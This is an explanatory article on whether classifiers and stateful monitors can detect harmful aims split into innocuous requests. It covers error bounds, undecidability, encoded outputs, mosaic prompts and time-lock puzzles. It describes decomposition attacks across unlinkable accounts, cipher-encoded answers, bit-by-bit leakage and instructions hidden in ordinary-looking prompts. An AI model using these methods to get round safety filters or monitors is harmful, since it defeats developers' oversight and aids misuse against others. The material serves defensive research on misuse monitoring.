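# Limits on detecting harmful intent when each request looks innocuous

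## What has to be detected, and the three main views on whether it can be

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, try to refuse people who want help with doing harm. A common tool is a classifier, a program that takes in a request or the model's draft answer and returns a verdict or a score for how suspicious it looks. Classifiers can work well when the harm is visible in the text. They have much less evidence to use when someone breaks a harmful aim into ordinary questions, puts them to the model one at a time and assembles the answers somewhere else. The dispute is over whether any classifier could catch that person without also turning away large numbers of people who ask the same questions for good reasons. It is partly about mathematics and partly about what real traffic looks like.

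Suppose a harmful task needs the answers to three questions, A, B and C. Students and engineers ask each of them every day, and each answer is harmless by itself, so only someone who has all three can do damage. A fragment is a single request that is harmless on its own but serves part of a larger aim, such as an attacker's request for A. A student's request for the same thing is a matched request. The two requests may be worded identically.

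Two weeks of traffic can look exactly alike to the company even if only one is dangerous. In the first week, three strangers who never meet ask A, B and C from three accounts. In the second, one person controls all three accounts and copies the answers into a single file. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds its argument on a pair of cases like this. The second week is dangerous because the answers are combined outside the service, where the company cannot observe it. This is called pooling, and nothing in A, B or C shows that it happened.

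*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 case from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Attackers went after thirty targets around the world, using an outside program to split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic detected them by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

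Splitting a harmful task into innocuous requests matters only in some cases. Sun and colleagues count a task only if the service refuses it when asked outright, the attacker's own weaker model cannot do it unaided, and a classifier should allow each piece on its own. If the weaker model could do the task, the attacker would not need the service, and if a classifier should block any of the pieces, an ordinary filter would be enough. Splitting also fails fairly often. Of 491 synthetic programming tasks they put through this procedure, 262 qualified; in the rest, the pieces did not work or did not fit together.

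### Errors, thresholds and overlap

A classifier can err by flagging a legitimate request or by missing a malicious one. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests (or users) that it flags, and the detection rate is the share of malicious ones that it flags. If 10,000 legitimate requests and 100 malicious ones arrive in a day, and the classifier flags 200 of the legitimate requests and 60 of the malicious ones, its false-positive rate is 2% and its detection rate is 60%. Even at these respectable-sounding rates, more than three quarters of the requests it flags are legitimate.

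Most classifiers return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a score becomes a flag. A lower threshold catches more malicious requests and more legitimate ones. Take a classifier with only three possible scores, which fall like this:

| Suspicion score | Legitimate requests | Malicious requests |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 50% |
| Medium | 20% | 30% |
| High | 10% | 20% |

If the company flags only high scores, it detects 20% of malicious requests and flags 10% of legitimate ones. If it also flags medium scores, the figures rise to 50% and 30%. No threshold fully separates malicious requests from legitimate ones, because their scores overlap.

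Total variation distance measures how much two distributions overlap. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, and it ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In the table, the columns differ most on "medium or high", at 50% against 30%, so the distance is 0.2. For any rule that uses only these scores, the detection rate can therefore exceed the false-positive rate by at most 0.2. The error bounds in this debate are derived from this relationship between distance and error rates.

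Relative entropy measures separation in another way, as the average evidence per observation for the true distribution against another one. Its unit is the nat, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For malicious requests in the table it comes to

0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.09 nats.

At that rate, one request provides almost no evidence. But fifty independent requests from the same malicious person would provide about 4.6 nats on average, enough to multiply the odds that the person is malicious by roughly 100.

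A combination of requests can also be evidence. If every attacker asks for all of A, B and C, and only one legitimate user in a thousand does, then finding all three under one account provides ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, of evidence that the user is an attacker, even when the wording of each request reveals nothing about intent. This is the main reason to hope that request histories help. But the company must know which requests belong together. A set of requests that it can connect in this way is called a linkable group. An attacker can remove the 6.9 nats of evidence by spreading A, B and C over three accounts that the company cannot connect.

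A company that can't tell attackers from other users can still stop some attacks by refusing requests at random. If it refuses a random 20% of all requests for A, B and C, the attacker gets all three answers only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), but a fifth of the matched requests also go unanswered. If the attacker can try each question a second time, the chance rises to 88%. A drop in successful attacks therefore does not by itself show that a defence can tell attackers from other users. To account for this, Sun and colleagues also divide the share of attack requests that a policy blocks by the share of matched requests it blocks, a ratio that equals 1 for random refusal.

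### Why this is not a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce an answer that its makers have forbidden. The attacker may disguise the request or escalate by small steps over a long conversation, but the attack only succeeds if the model outputs forbidden text, which a filter on its outputs could catch. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to distinguish jailbreaks from splitting. Some jailbreaks break a harmful phrase into pieces and have the model reassemble it, which looks a lot like splitting, but the output is still objectionable and an output filter can still stop it. The person who asks A, B and C needs no objectionable output, because they infer the forbidden knowledge from permitted answers. The paper calls such a person an inferential adversary.

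In their experiment, a small model had to answer hazardous biology and chemistry questions with help from a larger model behind a safety filter. The small model either split each question into subquestions or used PAIR, a standard automated jailbreak. On the biology questions, with a Mistral model as the attacker, the filter raised an average of 0.34 flags per attack for splitting and 1.15 for PAIR. With a Llama model, the figures were 0.03 and 0.13. An attack typically took six exchanges, so the filter missed most exchanges under both methods, and it flagged splitting less often than PAIR.

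Making a model harder to jailbreak therefore does little to stop splitting, but defenses against splitting may also help against jailbreaks. Brown and colleagues found that a monitor they built to catch split tasks also caught jailbreakers, because people developing a jailbreak tend to reuse variants of it across accounts.

### Three things "impossible" can mean

Claims that detection is impossible come in three sorts, and the remedies are different.

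An information-theoretic limit applies when the data do not contain the needed evidence. In the two weeks described above, the company's records are identical, so any procedure it runs on them behaves the same way in both. Sun and colleagues give their ideal defender unlimited computation and perfect knowledge of what each request provides, and it still cannot tell the two cases apart. Adding anything the company computes from the same records, including the model's internal activations, does not help, so telling the cases apart would require new data.

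A computational limit applies when the evidence is present but extracting it takes too much computation. In public-key encryption, for example, the scrambled text and the public key fully determine the message, but recovering it without the secret key would take longer than anyone can wait. Everyday limits are milder. Brown and colleagues point out that regrouping all earlier transcripts for every new request takes computation that grows with the square of their number, which is far too slow for live traffic, so their monitor compares each request with a much smaller set of summaries. Better algorithms or faster hardware can shift these milder limits.

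A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to filters through Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A filter that must judge what a user's code would do faces that problem. As Glukhov and colleagues concede, the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is bounded. The theorem also rules out only a filter that is right about every program, so one that errs on unusual programs may still work well on most of the programs people send.

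For A, B and C, the main concern is the information-theoretic limit. The questions are short and plain, and someone who understood A perfectly would still not know whose file the answer ends up in.

### Three views

The most pessimistic view about classifiers is that they fail because harmful use overlaps with legitimate use. Its main proponents are David Glukhov, of the University of Toronto, and his colleagues, who argued in 2023 that harmful outputs are made of parts, that a model must be free to produce those parts to be useful, and that a filter on one conversation has no access to the other conversations or to the plan that joins them. Their 2024 paper adds a proof that defences which cap what an attacker can learn also make the model less useful to legitimate users. They acknowledged in the 2023 paper that the attacker has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together.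 That restriction now looks weaker. In tests by Brown and colleagues, a model that solved none of the hard security exercises by itself solved 37% to 40% of them once it could plan the work and hand out the pieces to a stronger model, which never received the whole task.

Developers of stateful monitors, which judge each request together with earlier ones, think harmful intent is missed because requests are examined one at a time, and that the history supplies the missing evidence. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested this on synthetic conversations in which a user feeds a harmful task to an agent piece by piece. With thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations, a monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful ones, and a monitor that read the whole conversation so far caught 96%. Attackers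 who use many accounts are harder to catch. The monitor of Brown and colleagues groups similar transcripts across accounts and passes suspicious groups to a language model. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attack campaigns at a false-positive rate of 1.47%, compared with 55% for an ordinary monitor. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, use the meaning of the requests and no account information, and report detecting more than 76% of malicious aims with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. These figures make it hard to maintain that nothing can be done, but they all come from constructed traffic. Pramod and colleagues state that good scores on their benchmark show nothing about robustness to an intentional adversary, and Brown and colleagues write that their monitor helps with distributed misuse but does not solve it.

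The remaining view is that only evidence from outside the conversation can settle the hard cases. Bowen Sun, who also led the earlier work on *TwinGate*, led the study behind this view. Sun and colleagues gathered 11,393 matched requests, which are harmless requests for the same pieces that make up 91 harmful programming tasks, and tested ten policies against them. A policy could refuse at most 1% of matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Each policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded a limit, and the public version of TwinGate stopped no attacks when held to both limits. This need not contradict TwinGate's earlier score, because the harmless requests in the earlier test came from general collections of instructions, not from people asking for the same pieces. On this view, other kinds of evidence or control would help, such as identity checks or payments that link accounts,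 permission for particular capabilities, and restrictions on the tools an answer can be used with. The tasks were synthetic, though, and Sun and colleagues do not claim to know how often real users send matched requests.

A company can act on more than one of these views at once. Glukhov and colleagues themselves recommended access controls and user monitoring in 2023. Sun and colleagues prove that history is enough for a useful defence when legitimate users return through recognisable accounts and the attacker has a new account and only one try. So a company could filter single requests for jailbreaks, keep histories for the accounts it can link, and ask for credentials before answering the few questions whose combination it fears most. How much each layer would add depends on how closely attackers' requests resemble everyone else's and how many of one person's requests the company can link,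 both of which the proofs take as given.

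## The case that no classifier can separate requests that legitimate users also send

If malicious and legitimate users behave alike, a classifier has little evidence to separate them. Total variation distance measures how much their behavior differs, and a short calculation from it limits how well any classifier can perform. A separate argument covers the case where some legitimate users behave exactly as malicious users do, and it usually gives a much tighter limit at the low false-positive rates that a company can tolerate.

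### The two error rates cannot both be small

Put everything the company can observe about a user into one record: the wording of the request, the age of the account, the time of day, whatever else it keeps. Legitimate users produce each possible record with some probability, and malicious users produce it with some other probability. Call the two distributions L and M. However complicated a classifier is inside, it ends up dividing all possible records into those it flags and those it lets through. Call the flagged set F. The false-positive rate is then L(F), the probability that a legitimate user's record falls in F, and the detection rate is M(F). The miss rate, the share of malicious users who get through, is 1 − M(F). Adding the two errors gives

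false-positive rate + miss rate = L(F) + 1 − M(F) = 1 − [M(F) − L(F)].

The bracket is the difference between the probabilities that M and L give to the same event, so it cannot exceed the total variation distance:

false-positive rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − distance.

Krishnamurthy (2017), in *Lecture 21*, a set of university notes on statistical theory, gives this proof in three lines and adds that randomness does not help. A classifier that flips coins is a mixture of classifiers that don't, and a mixture cannot beat its best member. Because the miss rate is one minus the detection rate, the inequality also reads

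detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + distance.

In the previous section's example with three suspicion scores, the distance is 0.2, so the two error rates must add up to at least 80%. Flagging medium and high scores achieves this minimum, with error rates of 30% and 50%.

If the distance is 0.1 and the company accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, it can catch at most 11% of malicious users.

Most of its flags will also be wrong, because malicious users are rare. If one user in 10,000 is malicious, a million users include 100 malicious users and 999,900 others. The company flags 11 of the 100 and 9,999 of the others, so about one flag in 910 is right. Catching all 100 would only improve this to one in 101 if the false-positive rate stayed at 1%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about systems that detect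 computer break-ins, and concludes that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in their performance. This problem is separate from overlap and arises whenever the false-positive rate is much higher than the share of users who are malicious.

The 11% is a ceiling, and a company may fall far short of it even with the best possible classifier. Suppose that the only difference between the two groups is some sign in the record, which malicious users show more often. In each of these cases the distance is 0.1:

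| Malicious users who show the sign | Legitimate users who show the sign | Best detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1% | 11% |
| 10% | 0% | 10.9% |
| 60% | 50% | 1.2% |

When half of legitimate users show the sign, the company can flag at most one in fifty of the people who show it without exceeding its 1% false-positive limit. Because 60% of malicious users show the sign, this catches only 1.2% of them, hardly better than flagging people at random. At low false-positive rates, then, the distance matters less than how many times more common a record is among malicious users than among legitimate ones. This sign is only 1.2 times as common among malicious users, so the detection rate can never be more than 1.2 times the false-positive rate.

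### When some legitimate users match exactly

Suppose that a share π of legitimate users behave exactly as malicious users do. They ask for the same things in the same words, from the same kinds of account, and in the same proportions. Whatever set F the classifier flags, a member of this matching group falls into it with probability M(F), which is the detection rate. Even if the classifier never flags any other legitimate user, its false-positive rate over all legitimate users is at least π times its detection rate. Dividing by π gives the law-matching bound ("law" here means probability distribution):

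detection rate ≤ false-positive rate ÷ π.

If 2% of legitimate users send the same requests as malicious users and the company allows a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it can catch at most 5% of malicious users. To catch half of them, it would have to flag half of the matching legitimate users too, which would raise the overall false-positive rate to 1%. If the company allows a false-positive rate of 2%, the bound no longer limits detection, because the company can flag all the matching legitimate users along with all the malicious ones.

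The distance bound can be far higher than the true ceiling on detection. If the other 98% of legitimate users do things that malicious users never do, the distance between L and M is 0.98, close to complete separation. At 0.1% false positives, the distance bound would then permit a detection rate of 98.1%, but the true ceiling is 5%. Showing that malicious and legitimate traffic are far apart on average may therefore reveal very little about the users who are hard to tell apart.

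### Groups of accounts and hidden messages

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) proves the bound for a monitor that looks at groups of accounts. The setting is distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train an imitation of it. The collector spreads the queries over many accounts so that no single account stands out. Each week the monitor examines the queries from all accounts and either raises an alarm or does not.

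Suppose a legitimate group is active in a share π of harmless weeks. It uses as many accounts as the campaign, its queries taken together follow the same distribution as the campaign's, and they are independent of everyone else's. A week with a campaign then has the same distribution of queries as a harmless week with the group. If the monitor raises an alarm in a share α of all harmless weeks, it can raise one in at most α/π of the weeks with the group, since otherwise the alarms in those weeks alone would exceed that total. It therefore detects at most α/π of campaigns. If the false-alarm rate is 1% and the group is active in one harmless week out of five, the monitor detects at most 5% of campaigns.

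It is demanding to require that legitimate users' requests match the suspect ones when taken together. Fifty accounts can each look ordinary while all drifting towards the same topic, and a monitor can use that drift. A legitimate group matches them only if its accounts' requests change together in the same way. Khilar's examples of ordinary users whose requests do change together are students with the same homework deadline and a company whose scripts send templated prompts from several accounts.

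Khilar traces the argument to secure steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocent-looking ones. Simmons posed the problem in 1983 with two prisoners who plan an escape by exchanging messages that a warden reads, without the warden noticing that anything is hidden. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's task as a statistical test between ordinary and altered messages, and measured the prisoners' safety by the relative entropy between the two. The warden can only guess if the relative entropy is zero, and can do only slightly better if it is small, because Pinsker's inequality uses relative entropy to bound total variation distance. For example, a relative entropy of 0.02 nats means a distance of at most 0.1. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, required only that no warden with a feasible amount of computing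 power can tell the difference. They proved that prisoners can achieve this if they can sample ordinary messages and if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist.

A malicious user who splits up a harmful task has an easier job than the prisoners in one respect. A prisoner has to hide a secret in a message without disturbing its statistics, and the other prisoner needs a key to extract it. The malicious user who asks for A doesn't have to hide anything in the request and can use the answer as it stands. But both need to know what ordinary traffic looks like. Hopper and colleagues prove that anyone who can hide messages in a channel must also be able to produce ordinary messages for it. Similarly, the law-matching bound protects a malicious user only if they can produce the requests of some real group of legitimate users in the right proportions.

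### Which legitimate users bear the errors

A classifier can have a very low overall false-positive rate and still block nearly everyone with a legitimate reason to ask. Suppose a service has a million legitimate users, and 1,000 of them behave exactly as malicious users do. A classifier that catches 90% of malicious users will also block about 900 of those 1,000. If it flags no other legitimate users, its false-positive rate is 0.09%. This satisfies the law-matching bound, since 0.09% divided by 0.1% is 90%.

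The overall false-positive rate can stay low even when a policy refuses every matching user, because those users are rare. Sun and colleagues write the overall rate as a weighted sum. Adapted to requests, the sum adds the refusal rate among matched requests to the refusal rate among the rest, each multiplied by its share of legitimate requests. If one legitimate request in a thousand is matched, a policy that refuses all matched requests and nothing else has an overall false-positive rate of 0.1%. Its rate among matched requests is 100%, which is 100 times the 1% limit that Sun and colleagues set for them. They set a separate limit for unrelated requests, which keeps those requests from diluting the result.

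Khilar found an example of this using 17 weeks of real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. Khilar inserted campaigns of 50 accounts sending maths problems from a training dataset. One detector caught the campaign in 86% of weekly tests and raised false alarms in 1.8% of tests without one. Khilar also inserted harmless groups of three or ten accounts that worked through a standard maths test, as a customer comparing models might. The detector raised an alarm for 88% of the three-account groups and 87% of the ten-account groups, nearly fifty times its false-alarm rate when no such group was present.

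Those groups were smaller than the campaigns, and a different detector could partly separate the two using that difference. It caught every campaign and flagged every ten-account group, but only 34% of the three-account groups. Because Khilar constructed the groups, these tests don't measure how often real customers run such benchmarks.

The accuracy of the flags also depends on how many legitimate users match. If 100 malicious users are added to the million legitimate users, 1,000 of whom match, then 1,100 people behave in the suspicious way and one in 11 of them is malicious. On average, no rule based on the same records can get more than one flag in 11 right. That is much better than one in 910, and a company with enough reviewers might find it workable. But a reviewer who has only the record can do no better than the classifier.

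Anyone who claims that classifiers must make "large errors" therefore has to specify which users they are counting. The false-positive rate may be tiny among all legitimate users, but among those whose requests exactly match attackers' requests, it equals the detection rate for any classifier. If the 1,000 matching users are researchers with no other source for the answers, turning away 900 of them does serious harm. But if the company can serve them through a separate approved channel, turning them away may do little harm while stopping 90% of attackers.

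The case is weaker for rare and specialised capabilities, where refusing everyone who asks may be acceptable. It is much stronger for common requests, such as help with ordinary networking code. If 20% of legitimate users send the same requests as malicious users, a classifier that catches 90% of the malicious users will also flag at least 18% of all legitimate users.

### Why a better classifier does not move the bound

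Neither derivation depends on how the classifier chooses F. A list of forbidden keywords and a large language model pick out different sets of records, but total variation distance is already the maximum over every possible set. More training can help a classifier find a better one of these sets but cannot add to them. The same limit applies to anything a model computes from the record, including its activations, because computing something from data cannot add information about what produced the data (the data-processing inequality).

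In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested language models against a limit of known size. An assistant tells a customer an item from the customer's own file, such as a delivery address, and a monitor judges whether the assistant has mistakenly given out another customer's data. The monitor is scored on balanced accuracy, the average of its detection rate and the share of clean cases it passes. By the same proof as above, this score cannot exceed one half plus half the distance.

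Xu could set the distance exactly. When a fair coin decided which of two equally plausible values belonged to the customer, the distance was zero, and nine models, ranging from a small Llama to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, scored at chance, which was the best possible result. When the leaked value was always of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address, the distance was 1. A 20-line program scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9%. In a further test, Xu told the models to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field. Their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8% when the distance was 1. When it was zero, they stayed at chance, scoring 50.3% before the instruction and 49.2% after.

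Xu divides a monitor's shortfall from a perfect score into three parts: one that no monitor could recover from the data, one that comes from missing background knowledge, and one that comes from failing to use the evidence and knowledge it has. Better training can reduce the last two. At a distance of 0.1, the best possible balanced accuracy is 55%, so even the best classifier falls 45 points short of a perfect score and beats chance by only five.

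The experiment also shows that a classifier's poor score does not prove that the company has reached the limit of what can be detected. The classifier may be failing to use some of the available evidence, as most of Xu's models did. Those models were not the strongest of 2026, and newer ones may well use more of the evidence.

### What the bounds assume

Matching means having the same distribution, which is a much stronger condition than sending requests that someone else might also send. In the table of suspicion scores, every score occurs among both legitimate and malicious users, but a classifier can still do somewhat better than guessing because the proportions differ. Xu likewise notes that two sources may be statistically separable even if every single record could have come from either. The fact that students also ask a question therefore doesn't show that no classifier can tell the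 two groups apart.

If the match is only approximate, the ceiling on detection rises by the size of the mismatch. Suppose again that 2% of legitimate users resemble malicious users and that the company allows 0.1% false positives, but that the distance between the two similar groups is 0.1. The classifier can flag malicious users up to 10 percentage points more often than the legitimate users who resemble them, so the ceiling rises from 5% to 15%. The classifier no longer has to flag both groups equally often, but the distance bound still holds because it does not depend on a match. If no legitimate users come close to matching, the law-matching bound sets no useful limit on detection.

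The malicious distribution also has to be the one that the company will face. Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya (2026), in *SwarmReconGuard*, simulated populations of up to 10,000 scripted users probing a web service for information, with each user sending only a few valid requests. One statistical detector caught 100% of attacks that used the two strategies it was trained on, with no false positives in the tests. It caught only 3% of attacks that used five other strategies. A large distance between legitimate users and past attackers therefore does not guarantee a large distance from future attackers, especially if future attackers can learn how earlier ones were detected.

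Both bounds also assume that the company has no evidence beyond the record. If the company adds a field to the record, the inequalities still hold, but for new distributions, and the distance between them can only stay the same or grow. For example, if 80% of the matching legitimate users could show a professional credential and only 5% of malicious users could, flagging everyone who could not show one would catch 95% of malicious users and 20% of the legitimate users who were previously indistinguishable from them. A longer history can help in a similar way if the company can link the requests to one person. Extra data does not help if it looks the same for both groups.

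Finally, the argument assumes that the company only observes traffic. Khilar considers a monitor that intervenes by slowing down a suspicious group of accounts during randomly chosen periods and checking whether the work moves to other accounts. Two groups with identical traffic under passive observation may react differently to this, so identical traffic no longer implies that they are indistinguishable. In Khilar's simulations, the test detected every campaign that shifted its work in this way. It also flagged a legitimate team whose systems switch accounts automatically when one slows down, 82% to 98% of the time. Against such a team, the law-matching bound applies again, to the reactions instead of the queries. The test is also slow, since twelve weekly periods take a quarter of a year, and any legitimate accounts in the group get worse service in the meantime.

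Tavakkoli and colleagues derive the distance bound for their own setting and list what a defender can still do. The defender can exploit a difference in the data, add context such as stronger authorisation, disclose less, or accept that some information will leak. The first option is unavailable when the distance is zero. Hopper and colleagues mention an early example of disclosing less in their history of steganography. Wartime postal censors often deleted innocent-looking sentences, or whole paragraphs, at random. Like refusing requests at random, this can stop a hidden message without detecting it, but it also removes text from innocent letters.

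## The case that filters cannot work in general: undecidability, encoded outputs and cryptographic hardness

The error bounds in the previous section depend on how closely malicious users resemble legitimate ones, but some researchers have argued that filters on language models must fail regardless of who else uses the service. Glukhov and colleagues gave three arguments for this in 2023, and Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, restated them with more discussion of their limits. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, used cryptography to prove that, for some models, a filter much faster than the model cannot recognise every harmful prompt. Only one of these four results, the argument about "mosaic prompts", deals with harmful requests split into harmless pieces.

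Glukhov and colleagues describe a filter as a rule that passes any text in a set P of permitted texts and replaces any other text with one from P, such as a refusal. They call it syntactic censorship when a company defines P by the form of the text, for example by banning a list of slurs, and semantic censorship when it defines P by what the text means or does, for example by banning instructions for tax fraud. Many safety filters are semantic, and the results on undecidability and encoding apply only to those.

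### Deciding what a program would do

Language models read and write program code, and a company may want to block code that works as malware. Rice's theorem implies that no filter can judge every program correctly. The theorem concerns Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory, and it applies to any property of their input-output behaviour that some have and others lack, such as behaving in a permitted way. Because programs are texts, no filter can judge every text correctly either.

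The theorem is closely related to an older result, Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it eventually stops. Suppose a company had a perfect filter for programs that delete a user's files. For any program Q that leaves files alone, the company could write a second program that runs Q and then deletes the files. The second program deletes the files only if Q stops, so the filter would show whether Q stops. Turing's proof rules this out, so the perfect filter cannot exist.

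The undecidability result does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited. A program with one kilobyte of memory (8,000 bits) can be in at most 2^8000 states, so a checker could in principle find out what it does by running it until it stops or returns to an earlier state. But the number of states has more than 2,400 digits, and the check would take too much computation to finish in practice. Glukhov and colleagues cite malware detection as evidence that the practical problem is hard too, since researchers there have struggled to build a general method for verifying what programs do.

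Rice's theorem is also compatible with a filter that rarely errs. A company could even block every harmful program by approving only code that a checker can prove safe. The theorem implies that the checker will reject some harmless programs, but it doesn't determine how many, or whether anyone would ever write them. Glukhov and colleagues concede that attackers may not be able to find the hard cases reliably, and that requiring a filter to handle all of them may be too conservative.

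Undecidability also has little to do with fragments. If request A is for a short function that copies a file to a server, any programmer can see what the function does, and it is harmless. Even a filter that could always determine what a program does would approve it.

### Answers in a code that the filter cannot read

The next result assumes that texts have a maximum length, so the difference between Turing machines and real computers does not affect it. An encrypted weapon design is as dangerous as the design itself if the reader has the key. Glukhov and colleagues include this in their definition of semantic censorship, so that if a text is forbidden, any reversible encoding of it that the recipient can decode is also forbidden.

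The theorem assumes that the model can apply any reversible encoding to its answer when the user tells it how. It also assumes that the user may be able to undo any such encoding, and that the filter receives only the answer, with no information about which encoding the user can undo. Under these assumptions, the filter must permit either every possible answer or none.

Suppose a model has only four possible answers, W, X, Y and Z, and the filter forbids only Z. A user could tell the model to swap W and Z, so that it sends W whenever the true answer is Z. Any W that reaches the filter might then be an ordinary W or a disguised Z. Under the definition, a disguised Z is forbidden for a user who knows about the swap, so the filter has to forbid W too. The same reasoning applies to X and Y, which leaves nothing permitted. The only way to avoid this is to permit Z. The general proof matches a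 group of forbidden answers one to one with an equally large group of permitted ones in the same way.

This proof concludes that a filter must forbid any answer that might be a disguise, however unlikely that is. It contains no probabilities, so it cannot show that a filter would make many errors. If only one W in a million were a disguised Z, a company might sensibly let W through.

A user would also struggle to find the right code. Anyone who can write a code that turns a particular weapon design into a particular bread recipe already has the weapon design. A user who doesn't know the answer in advance has to use a general method of encryption, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, and standard encryption turns text into strings that look like nonsense. A company could refuse to send such strings. A stricter company could allow only answers that fit a short list of vetted templates, which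 an encrypted answer would almost never match by chance, but a model limited to templates is much less useful.

The assumption about the model was only partly true in 2024. Glukhov and colleagues showed GPT-4-turbo giving a dangerous answer in a simple, well-known cipher with only a few mistakes. GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo recognised the encoded answer as harmful, but versions of GPT-3.5 did not. With a slight variation of the cipher, GPT-4-turbo's answers became incoherent, and the models could no longer judge encoded answers. Models that can run code can carry out an encoding exactly, so the assumption fits them better.

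As Glukhov and colleagues state, the theorem does not apply to a filter that sees both the prompt and the answer. If the prompt explains the code, the filter can use the explanation to decode the answer, or the company can refuse the request because it asks for a code. An attacker might still get through by describing the code with a program too complicated for the filter to understand, which is again the problem of judging programs.

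The attacker might also share a secret key with the model. In Diffie–Hellman key exchange, two parties agree on a key by exchanging messages that anyone can read. A filter with unlimited computing power could work out the key from those messages, but a real filter could not. Even unlimited computing power could not break a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and used only once, because the encrypted text fits every possible message of that length equally well. But the model would need to have that key already, and the only way Glukhov and colleagues suggest this could happen is that someone plants it in the training data.

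The theorem as stated therefore doesn't apply to a filter that sees the prompt, but some versions of the attack still work against such a filter. If the attack uses ordinary encryption, though, the filter may be able to tell that the user and the model are exchanging something unreadable, and a company could refuse such exchanges without inconveniencing many people.

### Harmless pieces and the plan that joins them

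Mosaic prompts need no code and no secret key. Glukhov and colleagues write a forbidden text w as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ),

where the e's are pieces that the filter permits and S is the structure that joins them. In the example used so far, the e's are the answers to A, B and C, and S is the knowledge of how they fit together. The user asks for each piece in a separate conversation and supplies S. Isaac Asimov used the same idea in fiction, as a loophole in his Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. Several robots each do something that looks innocent, and together they poison someone.

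The filter is right to pass every piece in such a case, because every piece belongs to P. The harm depends on S, which never enters the service, so a more intelligent filter applying the same rule would pass the same pieces. The company could remove a piece from P, but it would then turn away the students and engineers who send matched requests. If nobody else wanted A, the company could refuse it without turning away any legitimate users. The argument therefore depends on legitimate demand for the pieces. It gives no error rates, but the bounds in the previous section can provide them once someone has measured how many legitimate users ask for the same things.

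The claim about mosaic prompting also rests on an argument rather than a theorem. The argument is that any forbidden text can be broken into permitted parts, because the meaning of a complex expression depends on its parts and how they are joined. This is trivially true of letters, which no useful filter could forbid, but Glukhov and colleagues point out that a user who can put the right letters in the right order already has the text. The attack is useful only if the pieces contain something the user lacks and the user can supply the rest. They conclude that the risk has to be assessed case by case. The risk is real in at least some cases, since earlier researchers had used the method to produce phishing sites, and about half of the programming tasks that Sun and colleagues tried to split met their conditions.

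In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues suggested that a user who doesn't know S at the start might learn it from the model itself. That would let people with less expertise carry out the attack, but a filter might detect a request for the whole plan. A weaker model can sometimes supply the plan instead, as one did in Brown and colleagues' security exercises.

Glukhov and colleagues argue that spreading the pieces over separate conversations, accounts or publicly available models makes it impossible to track the whole. This claim is too strong for accounts at a single company, because the company may be able to link them. The claim is more convincing when the pieces come from competing companies that do not share records.

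The most extreme version of the argument combines mosaic prompts with encoding. Suppose an output filter permits only two answers, "yes" and "no". In principle, a model that can convert text to bits could still reveal a forbidden text one bit per conversation. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 conversations. An output filter alone can therefore rule out every leak only if the model always gives the same answer. But each prompt would have to contain an instruction about the encoding, so the result matters much less for a company that also checks prompts.

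Vetted templates do not solve the problem either. A company with 1,000 approved answers can check each one, but they form a billion ordered sequences of three, and the company would have to judge what a person could do with each sequence. Glukhov's later work measures how much information the answers leak instead of judging whether each text is permitted.

### Instructions locked behind a long computation

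Ordinary encryption usually leaves a visible sign that a filter can act on. However, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacker can also hide a harmful instruction inside a prompt that looks entirely ordinary. The attacker doesn't need to share a secret with the model, but the model must spend more time on the prompt than the filter can.

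The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve, and extra processors do not speed up the solution. To make one, multiply two large primes to get n, and choose a number r. The solution comes from squaring r a total of t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n:

solution = r^(2^t) mod n.

Suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so that n = 77, and let r = 2 and t = 10. The solver has to square r ten times modulo n, which gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Someone who knows the primes can instead divide 2^10 = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keep the remainder 4, and compute 2^4 = 16 directly. When the primes have hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to find them from n, so the solver apparently has to do all t squarings. Nobody has proved that there is no faster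 way, but Ball and colleagues assume there is none, based on decades of experience in cryptography.

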